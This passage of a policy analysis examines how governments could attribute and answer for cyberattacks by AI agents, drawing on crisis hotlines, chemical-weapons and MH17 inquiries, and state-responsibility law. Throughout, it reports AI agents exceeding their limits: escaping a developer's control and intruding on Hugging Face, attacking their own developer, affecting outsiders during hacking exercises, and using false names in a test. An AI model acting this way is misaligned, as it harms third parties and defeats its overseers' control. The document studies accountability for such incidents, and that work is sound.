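Chinese commanders do take calls when they have reason to. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, and assured him that none was coming. In the balloon case, the balloon was China's own and an embarrassment, so Beijing had little to gain from talking. If an AI agent were also damaging Chinese ports and power stations, or if Beijing were falsely accused, it would have much more to lose by staying silent.

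Governments can also reduce how many decisions officials have to make during a crisis. Russia's notice of its missile launch in 2024 went out automatically, according to the Kremlin. Washington and Beijing could authorise their duty officers in advance to confirm that a message has arrived and that somebody is looking into it. If only top leaders can decide anything further, the channel should reach them quickly, as the Moscow hotline was designed to do.

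The two governments seem to recognise the problem. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), although the Chinese statement gave few details. A signed memorandum would not refute Freeman, since the existing hotline also rested on an agreement. Records of how long each side took to answer unannounced test calls would be better evidence.

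### "This was not ours"

Even a prompt answer needs to be verified, which means checking it against evidence that the answering government does not control. Johnson's 1967 message about the warplanes was easy to verify because Soviet ships were following the American fleet and their crews could see where the aircraft went. A government accused of an AI attack would have more trouble finding something that the other side could observe for itself.

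A government that says "This was not ours" is speaking for every ministry, company, laboratory and criminal on its territory, which makes the claim especially hard to support. Some of them may not know what their own agents have done, as OpenAI did not at first. In the first hours, a careful government would therefore claim less, perhaps only that none of its agencies had ordered the attack and that it had asked its AI companies to search their logs for the traces the victim had supplied. If a company found a match, the victim could compare it with its own records. If none did, the victim would have to take the government's word that the search was thorough.

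A government might also point out that its own systems were under attack. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an AI system can attack its own developer, as OpenAI's agents did. Independent data would be better. If network operators in a third country had recorded the attack coming from somewhere else, the accused government could refer the victim to those operators. NATO radar data cleared Russia in a similar way over Przewodów, when nobody would have trusted Russia's own radar data.

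### "This was an accident"

A government that calls an event an accident is admitting that the AI agent came from its side and claiming that nobody ordered the attack. The admission is fairly easy to check within hours. The owner can name the stolen credentials, the servers and the times, and the victim can look for them in its own logs, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did. The owner can also announce a shutdown of the agent in advance, so the victim can see whether the activity stops. Stopping it would protect the power stations that have not yet failed, even though it would not prove whether anyone ordered the attack. If the activity continues, either the owner has lost control or there is another agent, and both sides need to know that immediately.

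Nobody can verify in a morning that a government did not order an attack. A government that had ordered one could supply the same credentials and stop the same agent once it was caught. Even with OpenAI's help, outsiders took about six weeks to work out what the agents at Hugging Face were trying to do. It is unclear whether rival states could arrange a similar investigation by independent investigators, which would be harder to set up than a telephone line.

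In the meantime, governments tend to judge an excuse by who makes it. The United States broadly accepted Israel's explanation for attacking the Liberty, although some survivors and former officials still believe the attack was deliberate. In 2023, Beijing said within a day of the balloon becoming public that wind had blown it off course, and Washington dismissed the explanation. Seven months later, after the US military had recovered and examined the wreckage, Milley said the balloon had collected no intelligence over the United States and that strong winds had probably carried it there.

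## What proof would other states accept, and when does a state answer for an AI system?

Other governments would also have to decide whom to believe after an AI catastrophe. A country that wanted sanctions or military help would need support from allies who had not seen its logs. Brake points out in *Cyberspace's Other Attribution Problem* that the victim of a major cyberattack would have to persuade allies of the scale and effects of the damage, even if technical experts had traced the attack.

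*Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017), lists what makes a finding credible: strong evidence, skilled investigators, a record of being right, a reputation for impartiality, and a transparent method with independent review. A government might have the evidence and the investigators within hours, but it could not build a reputation for impartiality that quickly, especially if it was the victim.

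### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Publishing intelligence can persuade other states, but the government that publishes it may lose its source. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Five days later, the United States played intercepted recordings of the pilot's radio calls to the UN Security Council, and Moscow admitted the same day that its fighter had destroyed the plane. Japan had made the recordings, so Moscow also learned that Japan could intercept its pilots' radio calls. Washington soon had to correct its transcript, which had left out the pilot's report of firing cannon bursts.

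Secret evidence can also be wrong. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intercepts and satellite photographs to the UN Security Council as evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Diplomats who remember that speech have good reason to want more than an American assurance.

Governments often publish less evidence than sceptics want. After the United States blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016, two agencies released technical details of Russian methods. According to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, these included little forensic evidence for the accusation. In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr describes a "cyber-CSI effect", in which detailed reports by security companies lead the public to expect more proof than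 governments want to release. Logs from a failed power station would be especially risky to publish, because they might show other attackers how to get in.

Evidence from a company is easier to publish, but outsiders may doubt the company's motives. Eichensehr notes that accusing a foreign government is good publicity for a security firm, and that the US government has reportedly supplied information for some firms' accusations. After Anthropic accused a Chinese state group of the 2025 espionage campaign, China's embassy in Washington complained of attempts to "smear and slander" China, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre.

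An accused state can also object that AI may have made the evidence against it unreliable. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) warns that machine-generated false signals and hallucinations are making attribution less reliable. After the false report about the Chinese ship, China could reasonably ask whether a chatbot had written the next American accusation.

### Blaming a rogue AI

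A state that ordered an attack could claim that its AI agent had escaped. Governments already make similar excuses about people. In June 2017, Vladimir Putin said that "patriotically minded" Russians might have hacked foreign targets on their own initiative, but denied that the Russian state was involved. An AI agent would be even easier to blame, because nobody can arrest it and ask who gave the orders. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was talking about AI in war, but his concern applies equally to cyberattacks.

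A state's claim that it lost control of an AI agent is weak evidence, because a state that had ordered the attack would also make it. Suppose, for illustration, that an outside government thinks it equally likely that the state ordered the attack or lost control of the agent. Suppose also that a state that had lost control would always say so, and that one that had ordered the attack would say the same 90% of the time. Hearing the claim would then lower the probability that the state ordered the attack only from 50% to about 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9).

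An offer to open the operator's records would be much more informative. Suppose an innocent state would make this offer half the time, since it has secrets to protect, and a guilty state would make it only 10% of the time. Starting again from 50%, an offer lowers the probability of guilt to about 17% (0.1 ÷ 0.6), and a refusal raises it to about 64% (0.9 ÷ 1.4). But more than a third of the states that refused would be innocent. Other states could easily disbelieve an innocent state that keeps its laboratories secret, and a guilty state with time to prepare could offer forged records.

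Even an honest explanation of why an AI system acted may also change. *Deviant Machines* (2026) rates its confidence about who acted separately from its confidence about why. For four incidents in which Anthropic's models affected outsiders during hacking exercises, it has high confidence about who acted and medium confidence about why. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic attributed these incidents mostly to operational failures, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and revised its explanation, but it never changed its finding that its models were responsible. A government in the same position would do better to say first whose agent acted and explain why later.

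### Independent investigators

Chemical attacks and a downed airliner have already forced states to look for investigators whom others might believe.

| Investigation | Question | Access | Time to a published finding | Reception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Secretary-General's team, Ghouta attack, 2013 | Did anyone use chemical weapons? | Sites, patients and samples, with Syria's consent | 26 days | Broad agreement on the weapon, none on the culprit |
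| OPCW identification team, Ltamenah attacks, 2017 | Who used them? | None inside Syria | About three years | Most members supported it; Syria and Russia rejected it |
| Joint team on flight MH17, 2014 | Who was criminally responsible? | Wreckage, intercepts and witnesses, but little help from Russia | 26 months for the weapon and launch area, almost four years for the military unit | Courts later reached similar conclusions; Russia denies responsibility |

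Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate a suspected chemical or biological attack, and the investigation does not need Security Council approval. The Secretary-General has no permanent inspectors and picks experts and laboratories from a list that governments supply. The team that examined the sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, was quick partly because it had arrived in Damascus three days before the attack to investigate other allegations. It had no mandate to say who was responsible. Although the United States blamed the Syrian government and Russia blamed the rebels, the two countries had agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons by the time the report came out.

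The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can name those responsible for a chemical attack. Its members created the Investigation and Identification Team in June 2018, by 82 votes to 24, after Russia used its Security Council veto to end an earlier body that had blamed Syria. The team looks for "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court would use. Syria kept the team out of the country, so it relied on material such as interviews, samples and satellite images. In 2020, it concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017.

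A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. A joint team of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine eventually traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence and found it plausible that the launch crew had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. Even this limited finding on intent took more than eight years, although investigators had access to intercepted phone calls.

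Davis and colleagues think the inquiries into MH17 and the 2010 sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan became credible because they were international and published technical details. That seems to overstate the credibility of the Cheonan inquiry. Investigators from several countries blamed a North Korean torpedo within two months, but China never endorsed the finding, and the Security Council condemned the attack without naming North Korea.

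None of these investigations could have guided decisions on the first day of a crisis. They are more useful for decisions that can wait, such as sanctions, prosecutions and compensation, if someone has preserved the evidence. The OPCW team's experience is the most discouraging precedent for AI, because an accused state could keep investigators out of its data centres just as Syria kept them away from the sites of the attacks.

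### An attribution body without states

Davis and colleagues propose a permanent Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. They would exclude governments from membership because states rely on evidence they will not show, make accusations for political purposes, and would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own hacking. The consortium would not need a treaty, so it could start work without an agreement between the great powers.

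It would have 20 to 40 expert members from technology companies, universities and research organisations. An investigation would run roughly as follows:

1. The victim asks for help and opens its networks to the investigators. Nobody else can start a case.
2. The members decide whether to take it. A minority could be enough, as at the US Supreme Court, where four of nine justices can accept a case.
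3. A small team, often fewer than ten people, analyses the evidence. Members work separately before they compare results, and others look for holes in the findings.
4. The parties concerned see the main findings and can reply.
5. The consortium publishes its conclusion, its evidence and its confidence level, with a minority opinion if members disagree.

The consortium would not recommend punishment. Davis and colleagues accept that it would sometimes need government intelligence to reach a conclusion, and that it would then have to disclose that.

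Eichensehr sees merit in a central body but doubts it would be easy to build. It would need support from parties with conflicting interests and would take years to earn a reputation. She also argues that there are advantages to having many companies and governments investigate separately, as they do now. The quickest don't have to wait for the most hesitant, investigators can check one another's work, and different accusers persuade different audiences. The security company CrowdStrike blamed Russia for the Democratic National Committee hack in June 2016, almost four months before the US government did. Britain, Australia and New Zealand added their own accusations in 2018.

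Choosing members would be difficult too. Davis and colleagues suggest Kaspersky, Huawei, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, among others, and hope that this mix would dilute any one state's influence. The United States has since banned sales of Kaspersky software and restricted Huawei equipment, so its government would be unlikely to trust a finding that either company had helped to write. Microsoft paid for the study, and Microsoft's own proposal would have included government experts.

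The bigger problem in AI cases is access to evidence. The consortium would depend on the victim's networks, but in the Hugging Face case the decisive match came from OpenAI's records. The consortium could ask an AI company for such records but could not compel it to provide them. AI companies would also be among the best qualified members of the consortium, though they would sometimes be suspects.

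### Proposals for AI incidents

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) comes close to an AI version of this idea, although it offers a framework for evidence instead of a new investigative body. Tribunals and other states could use it to make separate findings on whose system carried out a cyber operation, who deployed that system and who commanded the deployment. Proving one of these would not prove the others, so investigators could not treat a recognised model as proof that someone ordered the operation. But the finding about who deployed the system depends on a record of the authorisation, which the accused state would normally hold.

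Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a US agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their complaint that outsiders could examine the Hugging Face incident only "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Their agency could demand documents and testimony once an incident met clear triggers, and the law would protect confidential information. This would solve the problem of access to American companies. Foreign governments might still see it as an American agency clearing American firms, unless it let their experts take part. An international convention already allows this in air-crash investigations, to which the countries where the aircraft was built, registered and operated can all send representatives.

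Most plans for international AI bodies aim to prevent disasters. Bayer (2025) proposes one led by the European Union in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*. OpenAI has backed a body led by the United States, with China as a member, to work on safety, standards and oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In November 2026, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Any of these could be given investigators, but states would have to include that in the negotiations.

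### When an act counts as the state's own

Even undisputed evidence about an AI agent would not settle whether a government was legally responsible for it. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, urges governments not to overlook existing international law while discussing new AI agreements.

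A state is responsible when an act counts as its own and breaches an obligation it owes to another state. The acts of state organs, such as armies, ministries and police forces, count as the state's own. Under Article 7, they count even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as the officials are acting in their official role.

A state is usually not responsible for the acts of private groups. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility makes an exception for people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and the International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. In 1986, it ruled that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but was not responsible for their abuses because it did not have "effective control" over their operations. In the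 Tadić case of 1999, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control" of an organised armed group, which is easier to prove. The commission's commentary follows the stricter test.

A state can also become responsible for private acts afterwards, under Article 11, if it acknowledges and adopts them as its own. Merely welcoming them is not enough. Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, apparently without orders. Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the court held that this made it an act of the Iranian state.

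### A military system that exceeds its orders

If an army told its AI agent to watch a rival's power grid and the agent shut the grid down instead, the army's government could not escape responsibility by saying that nobody ordered the shutdown. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) treats this as simple because when a state organ deploys the system, the organ's conduct is the state's conduct, whatever carried out the individual action. Many lawyers reach the same result by treating the system as a weapon or tool. Others would treat a system that can rewrite its own rules as an agent of the state, comparable to an organ, because no officer really chose what it did.

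The real dispute is whether the state has broken a rule. Some rules depend on intent or negligence, and the law is unclear about how careful a state must be before it lets an AI system use force. Under strict liability, a mistaken attack would be unlawful however well the army had tested the system. A more lenient view excuses an honest and reasonable mistake, though some lawyers would then expect extra precautions, such as trying to hack the system and testing it against other AI systems. The state could also plead force majeure, an irresistible event beyond its control, but not if its own conduct caused the situation or it had accepted the risk. A government that deployed an agent knowing that such agents sometimes exceed their limits would have trouble showing that it had neither caused the situation nor accepted the risk.

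If a third country hijacked the system, most lawyers would look first at the hijacker, though they might still blame the owner for poor security. Criminal responsibility is harder to assign in all these cases, because war crimes generally require a person with a guilty mind. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* argues that autonomy causes problems for criminal responsibility, not for state responsibility. According to *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, most of the legal debate has concerned autonomous weapons, with little attention to other military uses of AI.

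These rules apply to civilian agencies as well as armies. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so the unauthorised actions its test agents took in July 2026 arguably counted as Britain's own. Those actions may not have broken any international obligation, since pestering a software maintainer under false names is much less serious than attacking a state. If the agents had shut down a foreign hospital, Britain could hardly have avoided responsibility by saying it was only a test.

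### A private company's escaped agent

OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and nobody has suggested that the US government directed its agents to attack Hugging Face. If the victim had been a French company, the intrusion would therefore not have counted as an act of the United States. A company's act could count as the state's if the company was carrying out government functions or if officials had told it to run the operation. A state could also become responsible later by adopting the act as its own. The Chinese government would risk doing so if a Chinese company's agent stole source code by accident and the government then defended the theft and ordered the company to keep the code.

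A state might not be responsible for a company's actions just because it paid the company and gave it a general aim, and AI agents could widen this gap in the law. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each. An intelligence service could fund someone who controls that many agents without choosing any target. Under the court's strict test, the state might then not be responsible for an attack, even though it had made the attack possible.

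The company itself may have to answer under national law, but the law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) finds the law unclear on both computer misuse offences and who is responsible for an agent's acts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that designers should bear more responsibility if they know they cannot predict their system's effects. It also argues that human rights law obliges states to investigate and prosecute the people behind a harmful attack.

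### An open-weight model run by strangers

When people with no connection to the developer run an open-weight model, the developer's home state is unlikely to be responsible for what they do with it. The United States was not held responsible for the Contras' acts even though it had trained and equipped them, so China is unlikely to be responsible for the acts of everyone who downloads a Chinese model. If a foreign intelligence service ran the model, the state it serves would be responsible. If a criminal group ran it, perhaps no state would be, unless one had directed the group or failed in a duty to stop it.

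### Due diligence

Under the duty of due diligence, if a state knows, or should know, that people are using its territory to cause serious harm abroad, it has to take reasonable steps to stop them, though it does not have to succeed.

The leading case began in 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, killing more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible anyway, because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, such as Albania's close watch over the channel, because a victim can rarely get direct proof from territory that another state controls. But it required that the evidence leave no room for reasonable doubt.

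This helps when the accused party holds the evidence, since a state could be responsible for ignoring a dangerous AI agent even if nobody found out who had started it. But a data centre is much harder to watch than a narrow strait. The US government could hardly have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, since OpenAI did not recognise them until a week after the intrusion ended. Some OpenAI staff had seen earlier warnings, but a government does not automatically know what a private company knows.

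Governments disagree about whether due diligence is legally binding in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands treat it as law. Britain and Israel have doubted that states have accepted a specific rule of this kind, and in 2015 a UN expert group listed it only as a voluntary norm. If due diligence is binding, a warning has legal consequences. In the hypothetical scenario, if a victim sent another government the network address of an attacking server in the morning, that government would find it much harder to claim ignorance at noon.

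### How sure must a state be before it responds?

A state's lawful responses depend on how serious the event was as well as who was responsible. Finlay and Payne (2019), in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks*, stress the difference between a "use of force" and an "armed attack". The UN Charter allows self-defence only after an armed attack, a term the International Court of Justice reserves for the gravest uses of force. A cyberattack that killed many people would probably qualify, but lawyers are less sure about one that shut down a stock exchange.

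| Response | Does it need a responsible state? | Can it involve force? | If the suspect was innocent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats | No | No | Still lawful |
| Countermeasures | Yes | No | The response was itself unlawful |
| Self-defence | Disputed when a private group attacks | Yes | Disputed; perhaps lawful after an honest and reasonable mistake |
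| Necessity | No | Very doubtful | Lawful if the strict conditions were met, but compensation may be due |

No treaty sets a standard of proof for self-defence. Many lawyers favour "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than a bare probability but less than certainty. The closest case to a model fingerprint involves a naval mine that badly damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf in April 1988. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. Other mines in the area had serial numbers that matched Iranian stock. In 2003, the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim of self-defence. The serial numbers linked those mines to Iran, as a fingerprint might link a model to its developer, but they did not prove who had laid the mine that hit the ship.

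The court reached that judgment fifteen years after the explosion, and governments under attack want more freedom to respond. The US State Department's legal adviser said in 2016 that a state must act reasonably on the information it has, but does not need absolute certainty and need not publish its evidence before responding. This standard is realistic about the limits of intelligence, but it also means that the accusing state judges its own case, at least at first.

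The law is also unsettled on whether a mistake can excuse a state's use of force. In July 1988, an American warship in the Gulf shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the crew mistook it for an attacking fighter. The United States claimed self-defence and later paid the victims' families without admitting liability. Some lawyers accept that an honest and reasonable mistake can excuse a split-second decision. They would find it harder to excuse a government that bombed the wrong country after deliberating for a day, because it had time to check.

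Countermeasures are normally illegal acts, such as suspending a treaty or disrupting a government's computers, that a state takes to make a wrongdoer stop or repair the damage. They must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. A state normally has to ask the wrongdoer to stop first, but can skip some of the formalities if it urgently needs to protect itself. According to the commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If China shut down an American company's servers over an attack that turned out to have come from criminals in a third country, China would have broken international law.

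### Necessity

A state can plead necessity without showing that anyone did wrong. Under Article 25, it can break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation. In March 1967, the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to leak oil. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The ship was registered in Liberia, but nobody protested. The commission cites the episode as an example of necessity, although Britain at the time pointed only to the danger and offered no legal justification.

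If an AI agent were attacking power stations from rented machines in an uninvolved country's data centre, the victim might remotely disable those machines without accusing the host country or knowing who had started the agent. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, accepts that states can plead necessity when they do not know who is behind an attack.

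The conditions for pleading necessity are strict, however. If the host country would have switched the machines off within ten minutes of a phone call, disabling them was not the only way to avert the danger. If a hospital there used the same machines, the harm to the host might rule out the plea. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression, so it would not cover bombing the data centre.

A victim state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger. If the agent had escaped from one of the state's own government laboratories, the state would probably need the host country's permission to go after it.
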